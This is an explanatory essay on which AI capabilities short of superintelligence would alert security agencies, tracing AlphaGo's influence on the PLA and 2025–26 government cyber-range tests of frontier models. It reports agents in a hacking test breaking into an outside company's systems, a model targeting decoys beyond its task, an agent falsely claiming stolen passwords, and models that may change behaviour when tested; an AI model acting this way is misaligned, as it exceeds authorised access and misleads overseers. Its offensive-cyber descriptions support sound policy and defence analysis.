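# Which AI advances short of superintelligence would alert national security agencies, and how early: cyber operations, intelligence analysis, military planning and automated manufacturing

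## What makes an AI capability conspicuous to a security agency?

Armed forces and intelligence services have long used artificial intelligence (AI) for particular jobs, such as translating speech or finding objects in photographs. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists, though several American companies say they mean to build one. Systems more capable than today's specialized tools but far short of superintelligence can still affect a state's security, for instance by breaking into computer networks. How early governments notice these systems, and how they interpret them, affects how much time they have to prepare for anything stronger.

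In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether national or international authorities would foresee an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in machine ability. He wrote that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard, presumably because almost everyone thought superintelligence was remote. He expected this to change once prestigious scientists came to believe it was close. The major agencies would then probably start to monitor the researchers, and a state could promptly nationalise any project that showed enough progress. The sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes the passage in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* and finds it politically naive, not least because Bostrom seems to assume that technology firms stand outside the national security apparatus.

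Later evidence supports Carrigan's objection. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite the awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, that the Pentagon's AI office made in 2025 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Agencies that buy from the leading developers are already familiar with them. In Bostrom's account, agencies would start looking once scientists held a certain belief about the future, but a working system can also draw their attention. A signals intelligence service does not need a view on superintelligence to care that a program can get into its networks.

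### Terms

An *intermediate capability* is something an AI system can do that matters to a state's security but falls well short of superintelligence. A system may have one such capability and be mediocre at everything else. A *security agency* is any state body responsible for defence or intelligence, such as a signals intelligence or foreign intelligence service, a cyber command, a defence ministry or a civilian cyber defence agency. A capability is *conspicuous* if such a body is likely to notice it, attribute it correctly to AI and take it seriously. If an agency notices a wave of clever break-ins carried out by AI but credits them to a talented foreign unit, the capability is not conspicuous in this sense.

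*Lead time* is the period from when an attentive agency could first notice a milestone to when AI able to threaten a state arrives. An inattentive agency therefore uses up lead time without knowing it.

AI threatens a state, as the term is used here, when it gives its holder (or the AI system itself, if nobody controls it) a realistic means of ending that state's independence or stripping it of the ability to defend itself. A stolen archive or a lost battle does not qualify, because with a lower threshold every serious hack would count as a threat. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the extreme case, in which one country uses its lead in AI to undermine another's very survival. That lead would have to amount to a decisive strategic advantage, which they define as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They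 think it not at all clear that such an advantage is possible, since its holder would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, but they add that a rival who merely believes in it may be tempted into preventive war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) allows for a lesser tier, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence.

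### How an agency finds out

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of how a government, in this case the United States, might learn of a dangerous AI capability. It describes three hypothetical emergencies: a company loses control of a system that is speeding up AI research, a foreign state steals the weights (the trained parameters) of a powerful model, and a model with public weights helps people make biological weapons. For each, the paper considers how officials would hear of it and what they could do. It divides preparedness into detection, escalation and response. Information has to arrive, somebody has to recognise it as threatening and pass it up to senior officials, and those officials have to be able to act in time. Conspicuousness, as defined above, covers detection and escalation.

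Some agencies learn what AI can do by using it. An analyst who works with a model every day sees how it performs on real data and at a real workload, including on classified tasks that no outside tester can set. But customers do not see a stronger model that the developer has not yet released, and they mostly ask a system to do jobs they already have. Gradual improvement is also harder to notice. The US military has been developing its Maven Smart System, which applies machine learning to surveillance data, since 2017, and a user who has been through a dozen upgrades may not notice which of them mattered. In the loss-of-control emergency that Wasil and colleagues imagine, the dangerous system does AI research inside the company, where no government customer would encounter it.

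Wasil and colleagues observe that researchers on frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time) are often the first to spot a new ability, and they recommend regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five companies. Such interviews can reveal what a company has not released and what it expects next year, but not what it has failed to grasp or prefers to keep quiet. For commercial reasons, a developer may also oversell a model to a ministry and play down its dangers to a regulator. Wasil and colleagues also propose placing auditors inside the companies, like resident inspectors in nuclear safety. Legal duties to report have been limited. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of large dual-use models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results, but it did not require them to run any tests.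 A company that discovered a worrying ability during development, outside a formal test, did not have to report it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An insider could still call the government, but in the same imagined emergency worried employees do not know whom to call or whether anyone would take them seriously.

Government testing lets agencies judge a model without relying on the developer's description of it. The British and American AI safety institutes can compare models and track results over time, which no single customer or whistleblower can do. In 2024 companies gave them access voluntarily, and Wasil and colleagues thought it plausible that the institutes would not get the most advanced internal systems with the safeguards switched off, which are the ones most worth testing. Testers also find only the abilities they look for, and months after release someone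 may discover a new way of prompting or retraining the model that unlocks one they missed. A model may even detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, a possibility that Wasil and colleagues include in their scenario.

An incident is harder to dismiss than a laboratory result, because the capability has worked against real defences. But the warning comes late, and it shows only what one actor chose to do on one occasion. Attribution is also much harder in some fields than in others. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and showing that a language model helped someone make a pathogen would be harder than showing that someone made it. Cyber attacks leave better traces. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, types faster than any person can, and its developer may hold the logs. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used its coding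 agent to carry out most of a cyber operation.

Agencies can also look for AI advances by spying on rivals. Bostrom thought this manageable if the aim was only to follow the leading project, since an agency could watch the few best-resourced ones. He argued that watching everybody would be far harder because AI research required only a personal computer. That is still true of research into ideas, but frontier models now require much more. Hendrycks and colleagues report that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade, and spending on that scale produces visible evidence such as buildings, power lines and chip orders. Wasil and colleagues accordingly suggest watching purchases of AI hardware much as analysts watch military procurement. However, a data centre reveals the scale of an effort but very little about what the resulting model can do.

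American agencies can study many Chinese models without spying. The Center for New American Security's *Red Lines* (2026) reports that at least seven Chinese developers now make systems with strong coding, reasoning and agentic abilities and release them as open-weight models, which anyone can download. An agency can run these models on its own machines, but this gives it no access to anything a developer or the Chinese military withholds.

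Openly published material can also go unread. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), gave a full page to an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change war. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* (2026), which translates and introduces the article, reports finding one brief notice of it in a Western newsletter that March and a partial, faulty translation on a specialist blog a year after publication. Analysts doing classified work may have noticed it sooner.

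Information that arrives by any of these routes can still fail to prompt action. Wasil and colleagues describe a junior official who receives a worrying report and cannot tell who should have it, and a senior official who gets it and does not see why it matters. The risk is greatest for capabilities that do not look dangerous. The head of a signals intelligence service would see at once why a program that finds unknown flaws in Windows matters, but would have to accept an argument about feedback loops before being alarmed by one that triples the pace of machine-learning research. Wasil and colleagues propose mostly administrative remedies: a hotline with trained staff, a dedicated preparedness office, drills, and "red lines" that would set an emergency plan in motion. They noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risk. The study covers the unclassified arrangements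 of one government in 2024, and its scenarios are hypothetical, so it cannot establish what the agencies knew privately. The cyber advances of 2026, which drew public warnings from Western agencies, suggest that escalation can work when the agencies already understand the capability.

### Alarm among experts and alarm among the public

Writers on AI governance call an event a *warning shot* if it falls short of catastrophe but could move governments to act on AI risk. Advocates of a halt to superintelligence research have drawn up eight conditions for a warning shot to be effective with society at large. The right-hand column gives a judgement of how much each condition matters when the audience is specialists with security clearances.

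| Condition | What it requires | Weight for a cleared expert audience |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a fair chance of happening | Unchanged |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | Unchanged |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Much lower |
| Sudden | People experience a distinct moment, not a slow drift | Lower |
| Unexpected | It upsets what the audience believed beforehand | Lower, since small surprises count |
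| Attributable | The audience sees AI as the cause | High, and it takes evidence |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | None for alarm, decisive for restraint |
| Response available | A ready policy exists, with people to argue for it | Unchanged |

Two older cyber attacks, neither involving AI agents, illustrate how visceral effects matter more to the public than to security agencies. In 2015 hackers cut the electricity of about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. Americans remember the queues for petrol that followed, while few people outside the security profession remember the Ukrainian attack. A cyber command has good reason to rank the Ukrainian attack higher, because it was technically more sophisticated and reached the grid itself.

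Suddenness matters less to people who keep records. An office that plots test results each quarter can see a gradual trend that the public doesn't notice. This advantage is fragile, because officers who use AI daily get used to it like anyone else, and those who begin as sceptics reportedly lose their doubts with exposure. Specialists who have predicted an event for years learn little when it happens. But if they have made an exact forecast, they can be shaken by a modest departure from it that a layman wouldn't notice, such as a model passing a test two years early.

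Intelligence analysts set a higher standard than the public for attributing harm to AI. A capability becomes conspicuous to the public once people believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI caused the harm. Analysts have to establish who caused it and with what, and they will often accept a plausible explanation that humans did it without AI. But they have access to forensic evidence and intercepted communications, and sometimes to the developer's logs.

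The list includes public backlash because the people who compiled it want restraint, and a badly frightened public might demand it. A defence ministry may be just as alarmed by a powerful new capability but conclude that it needs more of that capability. So an event can fail to be a warning shot in the list's sense and still put every relevant agency on alert.

### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

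The best-documented case of a military taking notice of an AI milestone followed AlphaGo's defeat of the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. The program, built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, could only play Go and harmed nobody. It used one kind of neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and it learned first from the games of human experts and then from playing itself.

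Chinese officers were writing about AI and war within days. *The Singularity Warfare* (Bariiev, 2025) cites an article of 18 March 2016 on a Chinese military website, which forecast that combat would become too fast for the human brain to follow and that machines would make most decisions. By April the journal *China Military Science* had published a summary of a workshop on the match and its implications for command decisions. That August the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body, published a call for a new joint command system. The National Interest's *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race* records that the department wanted the PLA to move towards "intelligentized" command and decision-making, the Chinese term for the use of AI throughout warfare. In September 2017 China's National Defence University hosted the first national forum on AI and war-gaming,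 where, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*, a system called Prophet 1.0 made its debut.

Elsa Kania, an American analyst who reads the PLA's publications in Chinese, reported in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) that the match had led to high-level seminars and symposiums, and that PLA strategists treated it as a turning point. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), her longer study from the same year, explained why. The PLA usually learns from other countries' wars, but it drew lessons from this game because Chinese commentators regard Go as closely related to warfare, with the board as the battlefield. If a machine could out-think the best human at Go, the reasoning went, it might one day out-think a general.

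The inference from Go to military command is weaker than it looked, because commanders, unlike Go players, can't see the whole field and have no agreed rules. Some PLA authors acknowledged this at the time, warning that AI was not "all powerful".

In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, Xiao analyzed more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao found a significant increase in PLA publications on military AI after the AlphaGo match, and calls the match a "Sputnik moment" for China. The analysis used the synthetic control method, which compares the real publication series with a weighted mix of series that the match should not have affected. The mix is fitted to the real series over the years before the match, and any gap that opens afterwards is an estimate of the match's effect.

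Publications measure attention, which takes much less commitment than procurement. The estimate also assumes that nothing else in 2016 pushed Chinese officers towards AI in particular, and several things may have. Kania stresses that PLA researchers were closely following the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy, an American effort to regain a military edge through AI and robotics. Chinese national plans had begun to favour intelligent manufacturing and robotics in 2015, before the AlphaGo match. According to a Hoover Institution essay, AlphaGo prompted China's state support for AI only "to some extent", and the first steps towards an American AI strategy added to Beijing's worries.

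The sources have weaknesses. Kania worked from open material and found no unified PLA view. War on the Rocks describes the Chinese military as opaque about its AI strategy and still arguing over it internally. Kania later warned that PLA authors use "intelligentisation" in varying and sometimes inconsistent ways. Writers can also easily mistake one officer's opinion for official doctrine. Bariiev, for example, credits the forecast of March 2016 to the Chinese defence ministry, but his own footnote names the author as Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College.

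Even with those caveats, the case is evidence that an AI result can alert a military without hurting anyone. The match was sudden, its result was unexpected, and nobody could dispute that a machine had won. Chinese officers also felt qualified to judge the field it was in. They responded by wanting more AI, and the interest lasted. RAND (2026), which reviewed PLA publications up to the middle of 2025, describes "intelligentization" as a top priority of Xi Jinping.

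The AlphaGo case also shows one way that alarm can be misplaced. A company built AlphaGo to play Go, but Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities", according to Xiao, whom Patell and Guest quote. This habit matters more now that the firms' stated goals are more ambitious. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's address to the Politburo about AI sees a growing sense among Chinese leaders that the United States intends to race to AGI, gain a decisive strategic advantage over China and use it.

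### Which capabilities to watch

If AlphaGo alerted officers because it resembled their own work, the capabilities most likely to alert other agencies are those that resemble theirs. Cyber attack and defence, mass intelligence analysis, military operational planning and automated manufacturing all qualify, because states already employ people to do them and know roughly what good performance looks like. Wasil and colleagues arrived at part of the same list by considering dangers. Their shorter scenarios include a system that could take over nearly all the functions of the US National Security Agency and run five to ten times faster, and another that does five to ten years of military research in one year.

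The four capabilities also differ in who would see them first. Attackers, defenders and victims all see a cyber capability in use, and some of them will talk. Intelligence analysis is classified, so its users would notice an improvement at once while others may notice nothing. A general staff can compare a machine's plan with its own in an exercise, but exercises are rare and provide limited evidence. Factories are visible from orbit, but the officials who follow industrial output tend to work in economics ministries, and may see a fall in the cost of making drones as good news.

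Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on other abilities, which they choose for the harm they could do. Three are central to their account of AI as a security problem: hacking, expert-level virology, and the automation of AI research itself, which they call "intelligence recursion". AI hackers and virologists would let small groups attempt attacks that once required a state. Recursion could escape human control or, if it did not, give one country a monopoly of power.

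Only hacking appears on both lists. Virology is the harder omission to defend, because the agencies have certainly heard about it. Wasil and colleagues assume in their biological scenario that national security officials have had several briefings on the subject. The case for leaving it out is that those officials know of the danger mainly through other people's warnings. An army that has renounced biological weapons will not come across the capability in its daily work, and it might never be clear that AI had played a part in an outbreak. Automated AI research probably does more than any other capability to determine the lead time, but there is little to see outside the companies that do it.

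A conspicuous milestone is useful only if it helps predict later developments. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a three-step method for finding milestones that do, as an alternative to surveys that ask experts when some distant achievement will occur. They point out that experts disagree widely in these surveys, and that the results don't show why they disagree or what would change their minds.

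Researchers first collect milestones from a varied group of experts, asking each only about what they know. A machine-learning engineer might describe the limits of the methods she uses every day, and a psychologist might describe the human abilities that machines still lack. Overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a causal graph of the milestones, in which an arrow from A to B means at minimum that progress on A allows further progress on B. The researchers pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows as canaries, because reaching one should unlock progress across much of the graph.

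Cremer and Whittlestone call the method a prototype. It relies on expert judgement at every step, including in deciding who counts as an expert, and they warn that putting numbers on the arrows may suggest false certainty when the question is very broad. For a security agency, the graph would also need to show who could observe each milestone. AI that automates AI research would have arrows running to nearly everything else, but it is the milestone an agency is least likely to come across in its ordinary work.

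## What have AI systems shown they can do in cyber attack and defence?

Security agencies know cyber attack better than the other three capabilities, because they carry out attacks themselves and spend much of their effort stopping other people's. AI models' skill at it is also unusually easy to test, because a tester can build a network, have a model attack it and see how far it gets. British government testers have measured models' hacking ability since 2023.

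### How an intrusion works

An attacker starts by finding a flaw, which may be a programming error, a careless setting or an employee who will give away a password. The flaw lets him into one machine, typically an unimportant one. From there he moves through the network, collecting passwords and permissions and learning how the machines connect, until he reaches his goal, such as a research archive or control of every account in the organisation. Most of what he tries fails, so he has to remember what failed, work out why and guess what to try next.

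Software has automated pieces of this work for decades, but a person still picked the tools and interpreted the results. An AI agent given only an objective and a network connection carries out the steps and makes those decisions itself. It reads the output of each command, chooses the next one, and writes its own program when no existing tool fits.

For a security agency, the main consequence is that more attacks become possible. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, treats skilled labour as the bottleneck in hacking. It cites a 2017 finding by Ablon and Bogart that vulnerability researchers stay relevant for only about three years on average and need about three weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack. A service with a few hundred such researchers has to choose its targets carefully, but it can attack many more if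 software can replace them.

Testers use two main kinds of exercise. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, the model has to break into one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, which tests a single skill. A *cyber range* is a simulated network that the model has to attack by carrying out many connected steps.

By April 2026, an AI agent could solve capture-the-flag hacking challenges, including harder ones that almost nobody had solved in an earlier study by the research organisation RAND. People in that study had up to eight hours, and help from the best chatbots of August 2025 made no statistically significant difference. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models that anyone could use in April 2026. It solved each of them in under an hour, for less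 than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The results show what a novice could do on these challenges with an agent, but not how much of the gain came from better models, because the second test also replaced a chatbot that advises a person with an agent that does the work itself.

### The 32-step network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models, often before their release. One of its cyber ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI counts the steps each model completes, so the range also measures progress in models that never finish.

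AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported the first complete solutions of the range. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced but not released to the public, took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each attempt on the range could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could expect better results.

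In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the gap between three completions and six could easily be luck. A second range, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence that the newer version was stronger than the earlier one. It centres on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The earlier version got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems and never finished, while the newer one finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

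Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run real network. The attacker starts with access to the network, so neither range tests whether a model can get in from outside. Nobody watches for intruders, the networks lack common defensive tools, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The lack of a penalty matters because AI attackers have tended to be conspicuous. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites a March 2026 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. AISI concluded from its April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had been given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

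### How fast the models are improving

AISI has too few ranges to plot a trend, so it measures the pace of progress on a larger set of self-contained tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. It uses a model's success rates to calculate its *task horizon*, the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. If the horizon doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) in a year.

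In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or growth of nearly six times a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

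The size of the jump is hard to measure because the test had too few tasks that could challenge the models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five, although AISI deliberately limited them to a small budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. By a rough calculation, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months takes about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview little more than six months after it released Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its day at these tasks, so the comparison may somewhat exaggerate the jump.

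The estimate of 4.7 months does not depend on any single model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures horizons for software engineering in general, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. The estimate is a weaker guide to real attacks, because the tasks cover only some of the skills that an attack needs and nobody defends the systems in them. Still, an agency that planned in November 2025 using AISI's estimate at the time would have expected less than one doubling by the time Mythos Preview appeared.

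### Attacks outside the laboratory

The first well-documented use by a state predates all these range results. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic described what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. People chose the targets and made a few key decisions, and the agent did most of the rest. The agent sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

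The campaign had real victims, a state behind it and a clear link to AI, so it meets most of the conditions for a conspicuous capability. But the link was clear only because Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions to its model. If a group runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer has no such record, and the victims might notice only an unusually active intruder.

Developers were meanwhile raising their assessments of their own models' cyber capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High. In July OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of the test. OpenAI later built a simulation with decoy targets to see whether its models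 would do something similar. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none.

OpenAI said in August that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them, of every severity in many hardened critical systems. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

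Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns the first condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, the component that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process. Working with human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and, in a separate exercise, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

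These are serious results, but OpenAI evaluated its own model, and a browser and an operating system may not count as "many" critical systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, provides an outside check and confirms a large improvement. Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, with challenges at four levels of difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite".

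### A hardened network falls

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, provides evidence on OpenAI's second condition. Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no deliberately planted route through the network, and its controls were much stronger. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the range separated office, management and research systems, gave administrators a dedicated workstation and ran automated protection on its machines. AISI told the models only that they had to take administrative control of the research systems.

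GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and used $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold out for much longer. AISI also reported that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on earlier ranges.

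The Astra models' consistency is also new. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which introduced an open set of cyber ranges, found that the systems of the time were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied widely from run to run, they lost track during long sequences of steps after the first break-in, and they left warning signs when defences were active. The Astra models overcame the first two weaknesses on the Zero Energy range. That range could not properly test the third because no human or AI was responding to alarms.

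The test had other gaps. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse such a request. Some built-in Windows protections did not work in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network had no real users and no cloud services, though most organisations now depend on the cloud. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*), although the models still had no login details. As with the earlier ranges, the test therefore gives little evidence about whether the models could get in from outside.

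The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human partner could all improve the results. AISI considers that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. They do support it for a carefully built network that nobody is monitoring, but they leave open whether the models could get past a competent security team. The NCSC made the same point when it urged British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

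For security agencies, how they learned of the result matters as much as the result itself. A state institute ran the test and a cyber defence agency had helped to check the target, so neither had to infer the capability from a victim's logs or rely on the developer's word. De Zoete's surprise shows that even people who build such tests had misjudged how fast AI was improving.

### Project Glasswing and the patching problem

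The skill that lets a model attack software also lets it find flaws for the software's owner. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The project would let those responsible for important software use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. In June the company added roughly 150 organisations to the project's existing group of about 50 partners, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

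Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report dated 22 May, says the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. (These are the software industry's ratings for individual flaws, not OpenAI's levels for models.) Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

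Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone may read and reuse the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain them. Anthropic's figures show a backlog of work.

| Stage of the open-source scan, to 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
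| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those disclosed, patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic sent to maintainers unchecked because the maintainers had asked for them directly. About one in seven of the 530 had a patch. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 patches for the 1,596 flaws disclosed across all severity levels, or about 6%.

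Fixing flaws lags behind finding them because most of the work after discovery still needs people. Somebody has to reproduce the flaw, check that it matters and write a usable report. The maintainer then has to design a fix that breaks nothing else, and users have to install it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were already struggling with a flood of worthless AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

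The count was also taken early. Software companies and researchers conventionally allow 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that period remained. Anthropic adds that it probably missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. Repairs were faster when companies used Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code. They patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they did not have to go through an outside volunteer. Delays are worst for widely shared software that nobody is paid to maintain, and much of the internet runs on such software.

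Some security specialists doubt Anthropic's account. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the project a fantastic publicity move. He denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic has not released the details needed to check its figures. The Firefox comparison does not settle the question, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found false positives among the individual findings it checked. It also questioned the severity ratings, many of which came from Claude. The dispute over Mythos Preview matters less to governments than to Anthropic's rivals. If ordinary models can find such flaws too, attackers will not have to wait for a restricted model to leak.

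### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Before any of these results, Andrew Lohn's brief *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) set out the conditions under which defenders would have the advantage. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In the longer study behind the brief, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, he collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI would change each. He found no single answer, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals.

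His case for defence begins with defenders' control over their own systems. They can slow down suspicious connections and require a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts important files. These delays are a small inconvenience to honest users but take away much of the speed that AI gives an attacker. Defenders can also run large models on their own servers, while intruders have to keep their traffic small to avoid notice. Finally, defenders are short of staff to clean up old code, correct settings and read thousands of alerts. None of this work takes brilliance, so a cheap and reliable AI worker would help them a great deal.

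Lohn attaches two conditions to this. The AI has to be reliable, because a bad patch can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent, whereas a failed attack does the attacker little harm. Defenders also have to keep pace with the discovery of new flaws and methods of attack. The 2026 evidence on the second condition is discouraging, at least in the short run. Anthropic's scan found flaws in open-source software faster than maintainers could repair them, and on Zero Energy the models found ways through a network that its builders had tried to secure.

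In the longer run, defenders have a further advantage. A software company can search its code for flaws before release, while an attacker usually has to wait until the program is out. If both have equally good models, a company that searches first should leave the attacker fewer flaws to find. Anthropic expects such models eventually to make software far more secure, and regards the period before that as the dangerous one. Mozilla's experience fits this argument, since it repaired the flaws it found. The argument is weaker if AI also produces new code faster than anyone checks it, and Lohn thinks AI will almost certainly increase the amount of code to protect. He therefore wants public money for software that its makers can mathematically prove is secure, and for ways of patching a system without shutting it down.

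*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from CNAS, the Washington think tank that published *Red Lines*, is more pessimistic. Defenders must protect everything, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. AI has so far helped defenders cope with this, but CNAS argues that newer models may help attackers more, partly because getting the best results requires ever more spending on running the model. At least on Zero Energy, money was no barrier to attack, since a successful run typically cost less than a security consultant charges for a day. Defenders seem to face higher costs because they have to search all their code and watch all their machines.

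Lohn became more worried after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. His brief of May 2025 had called layered defences "promising" against large numbers of intelligent attackers. In December he wrote an opinion piece for *The National Interest*, which CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises. The piece argued that adaptive attackers operating at scale threaten "defence in depth", the practice of using several barriers so that an intruder gives up or is detected. A human intruder gets tired and has other targets, but an agent can keep trying for 40 hours. Zero Energy's layers failed in this way, though it had no defenders to respond while the layers delayed the attacker.

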